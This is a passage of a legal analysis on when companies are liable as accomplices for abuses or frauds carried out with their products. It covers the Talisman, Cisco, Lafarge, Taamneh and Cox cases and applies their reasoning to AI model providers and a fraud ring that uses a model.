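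| Buckee's letter | It is a protest, so it helps the company | It is some of the best evidence that the chief executive knew |
| Royalties to the government | Nobody showed that Talisman wanted the money to pay for abuses | Talisman could foresee some military spending, but the link to any one attack may be too weak |

The Second Circuit wrote that evidence of knowledge and protest "cuts against" liability, because a company that complains about bombing presumably does not want it. That is a reasonable finding about Talisman's aims, but it means a company can improve its legal position under a purpose standard by writing a letter that changes nothing. Under a knowledge standard, a cautious lawyer might tell the chief executive not to write the letter, because it would be evidence that the company knew about the bombing.

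The plaintiffs could still have lost under a knowledge standard. The trial judge had found that at most three of them could plausibly connect their injuries to attacks launched with the consortium's help, and no admissible evidence showed which aircraft had flown which missions. Talisman had also acted through a subsidiary that owned only part of the consortium, but the appeal judges largely set aside corporate structure and relied mainly on the absence of purpose.

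They also thought, as a matter of policy, that private plaintiffs could in effect impose an embargo if companies were liable for doing ordinary business in a country while knowing about its government's abuses. This is a good argument against holding every investor in Sudan responsible. It is weaker against a knowledge standard that also requires a substantial effect on particular crimes, because most investors do nothing, such as refueling bombers, that would meet that requirement.

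### The split between the appeals courts

Talisman's judges took their rule from an earlier opinion by Judge Robert Katzmann, who had looked for common ground among the sources of international law. He found that every source that recognised aiding and abetting would hold a helper liable for acting with purpose. The sources did not agree about helpers who merely knew they were helping, because the Rome Statute appeared to require more. Because *Sosa* requires near-universal acceptance, this difference is the strongest argument for the purpose standard in these suits.

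The Second Circuit's historical claim is much weaker. The court said that international law at the time of the Nuremberg trials punished helpers only if their purpose was to further the crime, and it cited the acquittal of the banker Karl Rasche. But the Ninth Circuit pointed out in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023) that the same tribunal convicted another banker, Emil Puhl, for knowingly receiving and disposing of property stolen from concentration camp prisoners.

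The Fourth Circuit also required purpose in *Aziz v. Alcolac* (2011). Alcolac, an American chemical manufacturer, sold thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and textile dyeing but can also be made into mustard gas. American officials had warned the company about export restrictions. In 1987 and 1988 it nevertheless sent more than a million pounds of the chemical to a new customer in Brooklyn, which it knew was a shell company set up to move the goods abroad. The chemical reached Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government made it into mustard gas and used it against Kurdish civilians. The judges dismissed the Kurds' claim because the complaint did not plausibly allege that Alcolac had sold the chemical in order to help Iraq attack them.

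Alcolac might have fared worse in a domestic criminal court, where a jury might have inferred intent. Like the morphine wholesaler in *Direct Sales*, it sold a restricted product in large quantities, and it also knew that its buyer was a front. But the plaintiffs would have had some difficulty under a knowledge standard too, because they still had to show that Alcolac knew the shipments were going to Iraq. *The Fourth Circuit Joins the International Law Improv* (Opinio Juris, 2011) called the ruling "plainly wrong" and particularly criticized the judges for relying on the Rome Statute while accepting that it was not customary law.

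Two other appeals courts required only knowledge. The Eleventh Circuit, in *Cabello v. Fernández-Larios* (2005), took the standard from American tort law. The defendant was a Chilean officer who had belonged to a squad that killed prisoners after the 1973 coup, so the judges did not have to consider a supplier who was indifferent to the abuse. In *Doe v. Exxon*, villagers from the Indonesian province of Aceh accused the oil company of helping the soldiers who guarded its gas operations to kill and torture people. The D.C. Circuit (2011) agreed with the judges in *Talisman* that international law set the standard, but gave more weight to the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which had to apply established customary law and had repeatedly found knowledge sufficient.

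The D.C. Circuit (2013) vacated the Exxon ruling because of two later judgments. The Supreme Court had held that the Alien Tort Statute does not apply to conduct abroad, and General Perišić had been acquitted for lack of specific direction. The villagers kept their ordinary tort claims, which Exxon settled shortly before a trial in 2023.

### Cisco and the Golden Shield

*Doe v. Cisco* resembles the police ministry's case more closely than any other suit. The plaintiffs were practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China in the 1990s, or their relatives. The Chinese government banned the movement's organisations in 1999, and the Communist Party began a campaign to make followers renounce their beliefs. The plaintiffs said officials had found them through the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system, and then detained and tortured them. One plaintiff represented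 a relative who had disappeared, and another represented a relative whose captors had beaten him to death.

According to the complaint, China lacked the technology to build the system and invited Western companies to help. Cisco, a California maker of networking equipment, began winning contracts in 2001. Its engineers allegedly created a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that identified Falun Gong users, and later added a tool that recognised images believers sent by email. They also allegedly built databases of followers' contacts, addresses and families, which security officials across the country could search. Cisco allegedly updated the signatures, maintained the network and trained officers from Office 610, the party body in charge of suppressing the movement. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression. No court has tested the allegations at trial,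 because the case never got past the question of whether the complaint stated a valid claim.

A district judge dismissed the complaint in 2014. The Ninth Circuit revived the Alien Tort Statute claims against Cisco in 2023, in an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon. She held that help counts if it has a substantial effect on the abuse, even if the helper did not specifically direct it towards the crimes. Cisco argued that police could use its products lawfully. Berzon replied that lawful uses did not make the help with persecution any less substantial. A former Office 610 agent had described the technology as the "essential means" of managing information about three of the plaintiffs and sending officers to arrest them. Berzon also compared Cisco to a military chaplain in Rwanda who had pointed out refugees to soldiers, who then killed them. Cisco allegedly gave officials the means to identify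 believers themselves, but she did not think this difference should matter.

Berzon sided with the Eleventh Circuit on the required state of mind. She reasoned that dozens of judgments since 1945 supported a knowledge standard, while the Rome Statute did not define "purpose" and lawyers disagreed about its meaning. This answers Katzmann only in part, because disagreement over the meaning of purpose does not show that nations agree on a lower standard for helpers. Her knowledge standard was broader than the *Model Penal Code*'s, because it included awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that the help would assist a crime. A company could meet that test without being practically certain.

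The plaintiffs cited several kinds of evidence to support their claim that Cisco knew about the abuses. Chinese officials had told bidders that they mainly wanted to know whether the technology could eliminate Falun Gong activity. Cisco's brochures and an internal presentation allegedly mentioned *douzheng*, a Communist Party term for violent campaigns against its enemies, and a software engineer called *douzheng* a major purpose of the software. Company files referred to Office 610 and to labour camps. In seven of the years from 2002 to 2010, shareholders raised concerns about abuses, and Cisco's own consultants sent it news about the persecution. The US State Department had reported on detention and torture every year since 1999.

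The bidding discussions and company files are much stronger evidence than the public reports. The State Department's reports would show that the police tortured believers, but almost every company that sold the Chinese police anything could have read them. A brochure offering the system for use against Falun Gong connects the seller's own product with the abuse. A plaintiff with only the public reports could prove that the seller had something close to general knowledge, though about one notorious customer instead of many unidentified ones.

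In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that the complaint would probably satisfy a purpose standard too, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its products to the persecution to win lucrative contracts. It relied on its own earlier ruling that a company had acted with purpose when it supported an abuse and benefited from it. The judges in Talisman accepted that attacks on civilians had helped the oil business, yet they found no purpose. Because the two courts applied the word so differently, adopting a purpose test does not settle whether a supplier who profits from an abuse will be liable. Tailoring is better evidence of purpose than profit is, since it shows what the seller was trying to make the product do.

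### What the Supreme Court decided, and what it left undecided

In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), Cisco asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide three questions. The second was whether a plaintiff must prove purpose or only knowledge. On 9 January 2026, the justices agreed to hear only the other two, on whether the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act allow claims for aiding and abetting at all.

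On 23 June the Court ruled for Cisco on both. By six votes to three, it held that judges may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that creating a right to sue is a job for Congress, and that suits about foreign abuses always risk harming foreign relations. Since this ruled out the main claim, it also ruled out a claim for helping. The majority left in place the three kinds of claim that, according to *Sosa*, the first Congress had in mind, but these concern piracy, ambassadors and breaches of safe-conduct guarantees, and would not help the Falun Gong plaintiffs.

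The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture while acting with a foreign government's authority. Eight justices agreed that this does not extend to people who only help. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented alone on that point, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber also subjects its victims to torture. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her dissent on the Alien Tort Statute. She argued that courts were not overwhelmed with suits under that statute, noting that, by one count, plaintiffs had filed only about 300 by 2022 and had succeeded in 52. The majority's objection did not depend on the number of suits, because it thought judges had no power to allow even one new claim.

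Cisco won because the plaintiffs had no right to sue. The Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's judgment without discussing whether a helper must intend the abuse or only know about it, so it did not endorse the standard in *Talisman*. The decision left in place criminal law, foreign law and ordinary tort claims, like those that Exxon settled.

### Lafarge's payments in Syria

France has done the most to apply a knowledge standard to a company. Lafarge, a French cement maker, kept a plant running in northern Syria until September 2014, though most foreign companies had already left the country. Its subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State, so that workers and lorries could pass through checkpoints and the plant could get raw materials.

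Investigating judges placed Lafarge under formal investigation in 2018 for complicity in crimes against humanity. A Paris appeal court cancelled this in 2019, reasoning that the company had paid to stay in business. In September 2021 the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, overruled the appeal court. It held that an accomplice must know that the perpetrators are committing or about to commit crimes against humanity and that its help makes those crimes easier to commit, but need not belong to their organisation or share their plan. Knowingly paying several million dollars to an organisation whose only object is criminal can be enough, even if the payer's motive is commercial. The court reasoned that a stricter test for complicity would leave many accomplices unpunished, even though their combined acts make such crimes possible.

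The judges who tried Rasche took almost the opposite view of commercial lending. But the French ruling concerned a group whose only aim was criminal. That limit resembles the German test for bank staff, and it leaves some doubt about whether the ruling would apply to a supplier to a ministry that also does lawful police work.

There was unusually direct evidence that Lafarge knew whom it was paying. In October 2022 it pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organisations and agreed to pay about $778 million. It admitted that executives had negotiated with Islamic State through intermediaries and agreed to payments that varied with the plant's sales, much like a tax. These payments went beyond buying safe passage, because Islamic State earned more when the plant sold more.

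The trial in Paris in late 2025 was for financing terrorism, a separate offence from complicity in crimes against humanity. A person commits it by providing money while knowing that someone intends to use it for terrorism, even if no attack follows. In April 2026 the court convicted Lafarge and several former managers, imposed the maximum fine of €1.125 million on the company and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. The conviction did not resolve the separate investigation into complicity, for which the 2021 ruling had settled the legal standard.

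### Surveillance systems for Libya and Egypt

Two other French investigations concern software. In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with Eagle, a system for intercepting and searching internet traffic. Reporters who entered a monitoring centre in Tripoli after the city fell in 2011 found Amesys manuals and files of intercepted messages. Libyans later told French investigators that interrogators had confronted them with their own emails and tortured them. A related company, Nexa Technologies, sold a successor system to Egypt in 2014, after the army had overthrown the elected president and begun a violent crackdown on his supporters.

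French investigating judges placed both companies and several executives under formal investigation in 2021 for suspected complicity in torture and, in Nexa's case, also in forced disappearances. The ordinary French rule on accomplices applies, so knowingly helping is enough for liability.

The case for knowledge is stronger against Amesys because its contact in Tripoli was Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. A French court had convicted him in his absence in 1999 for an airliner bombing that killed 170 people. Amesys replied that it had signed the contract while Western governments were restoring relations with Libya, and that the system was for fighting terrorism and crime. That reply would be more convincing if Amesys had sold a general monitoring tool to a reformed police force instead of supplying al-Senussi.

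A Paris appeal court later upheld the formal investigation of Amesys but cancelled Nexa's, leaving Nexa an "assisted witness", an intermediate status which means the evidence against it was weaker. Neither case had reached trial by 2025, more than a decade after human rights groups filed the first complaint, and such a long delay limits how much a knowledge standard helps victims.

### Two more cases about Sudan

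Lundin Oil, a Swedish company, held the concession next to Talisman's. In 2021, Swedish prosecutors charged its former chairman, Ian Lundin, and its former chief executive, Alex Schneiter, with complicity in war crimes between 1999 and 2003. They allege that Lundin Oil asked the Sudanese government to put its army in charge of security around the company's operations, even though the army would have to take the area by force to secure it. Soldiers and allied militias then attacked villages from the air and on the ground.

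Swedish law requires intent, which includes being aware of a risk and indifferent to whether it comes about. Prosecutors therefore argue, partly from the company's internal reports, that the two men either understood that the army would fight unlawfully or did not care whether it did. The trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023, with hearings scheduled into 2026. Both men deny the charges.

Under this standard, Buckee's letter to the defence minister could count both for and against Talisman. It shows that he knew of the risk but was not indifferent to it, at least until he stopped objecting to the gunships. If the Swedish allegation is true, Lundin asked for the military operation instead of tolerating the army's use of its facilities. Talisman's judges did not find that Talisman had made such a request. Lundin's request would be some evidence of purpose, though perhaps only of wanting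 the area secured.

The French bank BNP Paribas gave Sudan's government access to the dollar system between the late 1990s and 2009, despite American sanctions. Three Sudanese refugees who had settled in the United States sued the bank in New York over the abuses they had suffered, and did not need the Alien Tort Statute to do so. Because much of the banking took place in Geneva, the judge applied article 50 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, which makes an accomplice jointly liable with the main wrongdoer. It was enough that the bank consciously assisted the government and knew or should have known that it was contributing to a wrongful act.

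This standard covers negligence, though the plaintiffs also had to prove that the bank's help was a natural and adequate cause of their injuries. They had good evidence of knowledge as well. BNP Paribas had pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The documents in that case included a compliance officer's 2007 warning that outsiders might see the bank's continued business in Sudan as support for the country's leaders. In October 2025 the jury awarded the three plaintiffs about $20.75 million. The bank said it would appeal.

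The verdict contrasts with *Talisman*, where the judges rejected the claims despite evidence that oil royalties had helped the Sudanese government pay for its army. As far as the evidence showed, neither company wanted anyone hurt. The different state-of-mind requirements explain only part of the contrast, because the jury also accepted a looser connection between money and particular injuries than Talisman's judges might have. An appeal court could reject that connection and leave the Swiss standard in place.

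### The police ministry's supplier

The company that built the ministry's system would struggle to deny that it had the state of mind any of these rules require, because the specification is strong evidence of what it knew. A court that followed *Talisman* could also infer purpose from the engineers' tailored work, since the supplier had no lawful business of its own that needed such a tool, whereas an oil company needs an airstrip to run its oil field.

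It is much less certain whether a court would hear the arrested believers' claims. They could no longer sue an American supplier under the Alien Tort Statute, and the torture statute would not cover executives who only helped. They might bring ordinary tort claims in the United States, under American or foreign law, but a judge could find that the claims belonged in another country or came too late. If the supplier were French, they could file a criminal complaint and ask for compensation in the same case, and prosecutors would need to prove only knowledge.

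They would also have to show that the system had led the police to them. The Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged this in detail, and the Libyans had seen their own emails in the interrogation room. If the system were installed on the ministry's servers, the ministry would own the records that could prove the link. A supplier with maintenance access might have copies, and a court could order it to produce them.

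If the ministry had bought only ordinary access to a model, the choice of standard would matter far more. Suppose an employee reported that officers were using the service to sort lists of funeral guests, and the company objected but renewed the contract. The judges in Talisman would count the objection in the company's favour. A French court could treat the same objection as proof of complicity. Under the Swiss rule, the company could be liable even without the employee's report if it should have noticed what the officers were doing.

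## Civil suits against suppliers of services open to everyone

American tort law lets victims recover damages from someone who knowingly helped the wrongdoer, so people cheated by a fraud ring do not need international law to sue the company whose model wrote the ring's messages. The usual statement of the rule is section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. Under that section, a helper is liable if he knows that another person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial assistance or encouragement. On its face this is a knowledge standard. But since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided three cases about companies that sell to almost anyone, and ruled for the companies each time.

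### A burglar's bookkeeper

The leading case on the tort rule, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), concerned someone who helped only one wrongdoer. Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed Michael Halberstam, a Washington doctor, during a break-in. Halberstam's estate sued Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch and had done the secretarial work and kept the records for his burglaries (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*). The D.C. Circuit held her liable for the killing, although she was not there and knew of no plan to kill anyone.

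Parr (2024) sets out the court's test in *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*. The principal must have committed a wrong that caused an injury. The helper must have been generally aware, when she helped, that she had a role in something illegal, and she must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, a court weighs six factors: the nature of the wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relation to the principal, her state of mind, and how long she helped. A helper who meets the test is also liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable result of the one she assisted. Hamilton had helped only with burglary, but violence was foreseeable because a burglar may well turn violent if somebody comes home.

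### The nightclub attack

In 2016 Congress let victims of international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", and it named *Halberstam* as the legal framework. Relatives of a man killed in the 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under this law. They said the companies had known for years that Islamic State was using their platforms, had recommended its posts and videos to users, and had done too little to remove them. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023).

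Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that the companies were generally aware of Islamic State's presence, but did not accept that they had knowingly given the attack substantial help. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes his worry that on a looser test "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services". Islamic State had used the platforms on the same terms as everyone else, much as it might use mobile phones or email. The companies' algorithms had recommended its videos, but Thomas regarded this as part of the ordinary service because the algorithms sorted all content the same way.

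The relatives' main complaint was that the companies had not removed Islamic State's accounts. Thomas treated this as a failure to act, for which tort law rarely imposes liability unless a separate duty requires the defendant to act. The relatives had identified no duty to remove users.

He also explained that a court can infer conscious participation in the wrong more readily when the help was direct and extraordinary, and needs more proof of it when the help was less substantial. The relatives had weak evidence of both substantial help and conscious participation. Even decisive help, though, doesn't make someone an accessory if he has no idea what he is helping with. For example, a locksmith whom a burglar tricks into opening a safe hasn't aided and abetted the theft, even though he made it possible.

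*Taamneh* moved the federal civil test some way towards requiring purpose. The statute says "knowingly", but Thomas read "aids and abets" as requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and he drew on the criminal cases that follow Learned Hand's formula. The facts, however, made the case easy for the companies. Parr points out that the relatives did not allege that the attacker had planned the attack on the platforms, that Islamic State had recruited him there, or even that he had used them. The decision therefore gives little guidance about a service that the wrongdoer used to commit the wrong itself.

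The Court left open whether a company might be liable if it gave a wrongdoer special treatment or encouragement, provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold terrorists something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. It also left open whether some separate duty might require a company to remove a user. The relatives alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with Islamic State but did not say how much, so the Court did not have to consider a large payment. Justice Jackson added that other allegations and records might lead to different conclusions.

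In 2021, before *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Second Circuit allowed victims of Hezbollah rocket attacks to sue a Lebanese bank. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that such claims could survive *Taamneh* because banks know more about their customers than social networks do. In this respect, an AI provider that vets its business customers and asks what they are building is closer to a bank, while one that opens an account for anyone with a payment card is closer to Twitter.

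### Gun makers and corrupt dealers

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun manufacturers of aiding the illegal sales that armed its drug cartels. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the claim, even though it had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. Justice Sotomayor summarised the decision this way in her separate opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), a copyright case.

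Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers helped with. It accused all of them of helping an unknown number of unidentified dealers, and the Court said that such a broad claim needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The manufacturers treated corrupt dealers no differently from honest ones, and they sold to dealers through independent distributors. Even if the manufacturers knew everything their distributors did, Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew, or could find out, which dealers were supplying the cartels.

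Under the Court's reasoning, a provider is also not liable merely because it knows in general that some of its accounts belong to fraudsters. The decision does not protect a seller that knows which dealer is corrupt and keeps supplying him, because Mexico never alleged that.

### From the Betamax to *Cox*

Copyright suits raise the same problem on a larger scale, since millions of people copy songs and films illegally and a rights-holder cannot realistically sue them all. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges developed the rules. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the usual test to a 1971 Second Circuit decision. Under that test, a company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringing activity and induced, caused or materially contributed to it.

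The first big technology case was *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a home video recorder that people used to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Sony was not liable, because the recorder was capable of substantial non-infringing uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. Sony knew that some buyers would infringe but could not know which ones, and it had no dealings with buyers after the sale.

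In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court considered two companies whose file-sharing software had lawful uses but served mostly to copy music and films illegally. It held that a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence of that object. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that rights-holders had sued. They had not tried to filter out infringing files, and their advertising revenue grew as more people used the software. The Court added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself.

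Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, did not try to attract customers who infringed copyright. Sony's music business and other copyright owners hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to find people who were sharing songs illegally. In about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to infringe. Cox sent warnings, then suspended service, and could terminate an account after 13 notices. It terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, and employees wrote that they did not want to lose the revenue. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion for 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but upheld liability for contributory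 infringement, because Cox had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. Writing for seven of them, Thomas held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its customers to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement, as in *Grokster*, or sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither. A provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers infringe and does too little about it, however many notices it receives.

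Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed only with the result. She objected that the Court had never said in earlier cases that these were the only two routes to liability, and that in *Grokster* it had expressly left room for other common-law rules, such as aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a man who tells it that a rival cut him off after years of piracy. She also thought the rule made a 1998 statute pointless. The statute protects internet companies from liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of terminating repeat infringers, but a company that faces no liability does not need the protection. Google soon dropped that defence in a suit over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). That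 supports her prediction about the statute, but it does not show that Google has become less willing to act on complaints.

Sotomayor explained that under ordinary aiding and abetting law, a court can infer intent from knowledge if the helper is certain, or substantially certain, of what will follow. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it can be liable even if he would rather nobody got hurt. The U.S. government (2025) had argued for a stricter test for liability in its brief supporting Cox. Under that test, a provider is liable only if it has a culpable intent, even if it is substantially certain that a specific account will infringe again.

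Sotomayor still found for Cox because each notice identified only a connection, not the person using it. Cox could not tell which member of a household had infringed, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served hospitals, universities, or smaller internet companies with thousands of customers. For a family home, this reason is weaker than it seems. A man who passes a gun into a room, certain that somebody there will fire it, is not innocent just because he doesn't know who will. Ochoa, who prefers Sotomayor's approach, argues that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement, which is a better reason not to hold Cox liable.

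Ochoa mainly criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a continuing service. Sony could do nothing about a recorder it had already sold, but Cox could stop supplying a customer once it learned that the customer was infringing copyright. An API seller can likewise cut off a customer, while a publisher of downloadable weights can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

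### How far *Cox* reaches

*Cox* rests on reasons particular to copyright. The Copyright Act has no express provision on liability for helping infringers, the Court was reluctant to go beyond its own copyright precedents, and patent law, which the Court treats as closely related, has statutory rules on inducement and on specially made components. Most suits over fraud or violence would instead rely on state tort law. State courts can follow *Taamneh* if they find it persuasive, but neither *Taamneh* nor *Cox* binds them on the meaning of their own state's law.

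The rule can differ greatly even between neighbouring fields such as copyright and trademark law. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa observes that, apart from "reason to know", this is almost exactly the rule the Court rejected for copyright in *Cox*. He expects trademark defendants to argue that *Inwood* can't survive.

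| Area of American law | What the supplier must know or intend | If it keeps serving one customer it knows is doing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tort, under the *Restatement* | Knowledge of the wrong, plus substantial assistance | Liable if the help is substantial |
| Suits over terrorism, under *Taamneh* | Conscious and culpable participation, with help and knowledge weighed together | Possibly liable, especially if the help contributes directly to the attack |
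| Trademark, under *Inwood* | Knowledge, or reason to know, that the customer is infringing | Liable |
| Copyright, under *Cox* | Intent, shown only by inducement or by a service tailored to infringement | Not liable on that ground alone |
| Federal crime, on the usual reading | Purpose that the crime succeed | Not guilty without evidence of purpose |

In one respect, *Cox* is harder to satisfy than the purpose standard in criminal law. A prosecutor may prove purpose with any relevant evidence, including a private email in which a manager hopes that a customer's crime succeeds. Under a literal reading of *Cox*, a copyright owner with a similar email would lose unless the company had also encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

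### The first rulings on AI companies

In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expected *Cox* to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do. Two cases in New York and California show how much the law has changed. In October 2025, five months before *Cox*, a Californian judge let music publishers sue Anthropic over song lyrics that users obtained from Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the publishers argued Anthropic's own guardrails, which analysed prompts and answers to prevent infringement, alerted the company to it. This argument would have been weaker against a company without guardrails.

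In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a similar claim over ChatGPT, under a test of whether OpenAI knew or should have known of users' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) warned that *Cox* might overturn that test. By August 2026 Ziff Davis, the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* had given up their claims that OpenAI materially contributed to users' infringement. According to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), Stein dismissed the active claims permanently, though Ziff Davis may refile its claims about newer models. He also refused to let the two newspapers add new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late. Since the publishers conceded the main point, these orders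 are better evidence of how lawyers read *Cox* than of how a judge would apply it to a chatbot.

In a contested ruling on 5 May 2026, however, Judge Jon Tigar let a claim against the chip company NVIDIA proceed. NVIDIA offers a toolkit, the NeMo Megatron Framework, for building and training language models. Three authors alleged that it included scripts for downloading and preparing the Pile, a dataset that contained pirated books. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform with substantial lawful uses and could not be "tailored to infringement". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), Tigar looked at the scripts, not the whole toolkit, and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he also accepted that providing them could be inducement,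 even though NVIDIA had not advertised them for infringement. The authors have yet to prove their allegations, but under this ruling a provider cannot protect every feature it adds by pointing to the lawful uses of the model as a whole.

A California judge found another way to avoid applying *Cox* six days after the decision. A photographer said he had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices about particular images and that the company had done nothing. The judge distinguished the case from *Cox*, where the company had at least tried to discourage infringement, and let the claim continue. That is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion in *Cox*, under which knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability. The ruling makes more sense as policy, because Twitter was hosting the pictures and could have removed them without cutting anyone off from the internet.

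The studios' suit against Midjourney, whose model makes images from users' descriptions, could be a more direct test. In July the company asked the court to reject Disney's contributory claim because of *Cox*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal replied that the decision still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement. Midjourney answered that the studios had alleged no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, as MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) reported in late August. The parties are arguing about whether Midjourney promoted infringement, but Midjourney's own system also made the pictures.

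### Whether a language model is a generic service

A provider can argue that a language model is a generic service, like internet access or Twitter. All customers get the same model on the same terms. If one of them is a fraud ring, nobody at the company chose it as a customer or reads its prompts before the model answers. The same process writes the ring's fake bank messages and a real bank's replies to its customers. The model may fit its answer exactly to one request, but a calculator also answers the specific sum entered, and its maker is not an accessory when someone uses it for tax fraud. *Taamneh* supports the provider because the platforms' algorithms chose different content for different users, and the Court still treated the algorithms as part of a service open to everyone.

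The victims could answer that the provider's model writes the ring's messages, whereas Twitter only carried Islamic State's. The fraudster sends a request and gets back new text that names the bank and answers the victim's latest doubts. The provider also influences what the model writes by training it and filtering some requests, whereas Cox could not directly control what its subscribers did online. Theresa Roy's answering service was lawful until she began matching prostitutes with clients. A human ghostwriter who knowingly wrote the same messages on request could hardly defend himself by saying that he offered his services to everyone.

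Unlike the AI company, the ghostwriter knows what he is writing. Tailored help matters to courts partly because it is more useful to the wrongdoer and partly because it shows what the helper was trying to do. A model's answer is tailored to a particular job, but it shows very little about the company's aims, because the same automatic process would have produced a suitable answer to almost any other request. In a tort suit, the answer should therefore count as substantial help, more so than an internet connection, but not by itself as evidence that the company meant to help with fraud. Under *Taamneh*'s approach, such direct help could reduce the proof of knowledge a victim needs, but it could not replace knowledge altogether, for the same reason that the locksmith is innocent.

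Matters are different if people at the company do the tailoring, for example by training a version of the model for one customer, switching off a filter for one account, or writing prompt templates for an unlawful task. National Law Review's *Copy That* (2026), written shortly before *Cox*, advises AI companies that marketing copy, tutorials, example prompts and default workflows can all look like encouragement to infringe. Somebody at the company chose to do each of these things, and a court can ask what that person was trying to achieve. NVIDIA's scripts belong in this group if the authors are right about them.

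Filters are harder to classify because they can provide evidence for either side. A filter that blocks most fraudulent requests is evidence that the company does not want to help fraudsters, much as Cox's warnings counted in its favour, and it would be perverse to treat the messages that slip through as tailored help. But the filter's records may show that the company knew about a particular customer. After *Cox*, that knowledge is not enough to establish liability in a copyright case like the one against Anthropic, though it can still decide a tort case.

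Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a separate defence that social networks rely on heavily, may also protect AI providers less because their models compose the text. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another", and a provider would have more trouble than a social network in arguing that its model's answers came entirely from somebody else. The Supreme Court declined to clarify Section 230 in a companion case to *Taamneh* because the claim failed anyway.

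### The fraud ring in a civil court

Suppose the ring uses the provider's model to write messages that persuade a woman to send it her savings, and she sues the provider for aiding the fraud. If no employee had connected the account with fraud, she should lose. The provider knew only that some of its customers were fraudsters, just as the gun manufacturers knew that some of their dealers broke the law. The quality of the messages would not help her case, because nobody at the company knew about them.

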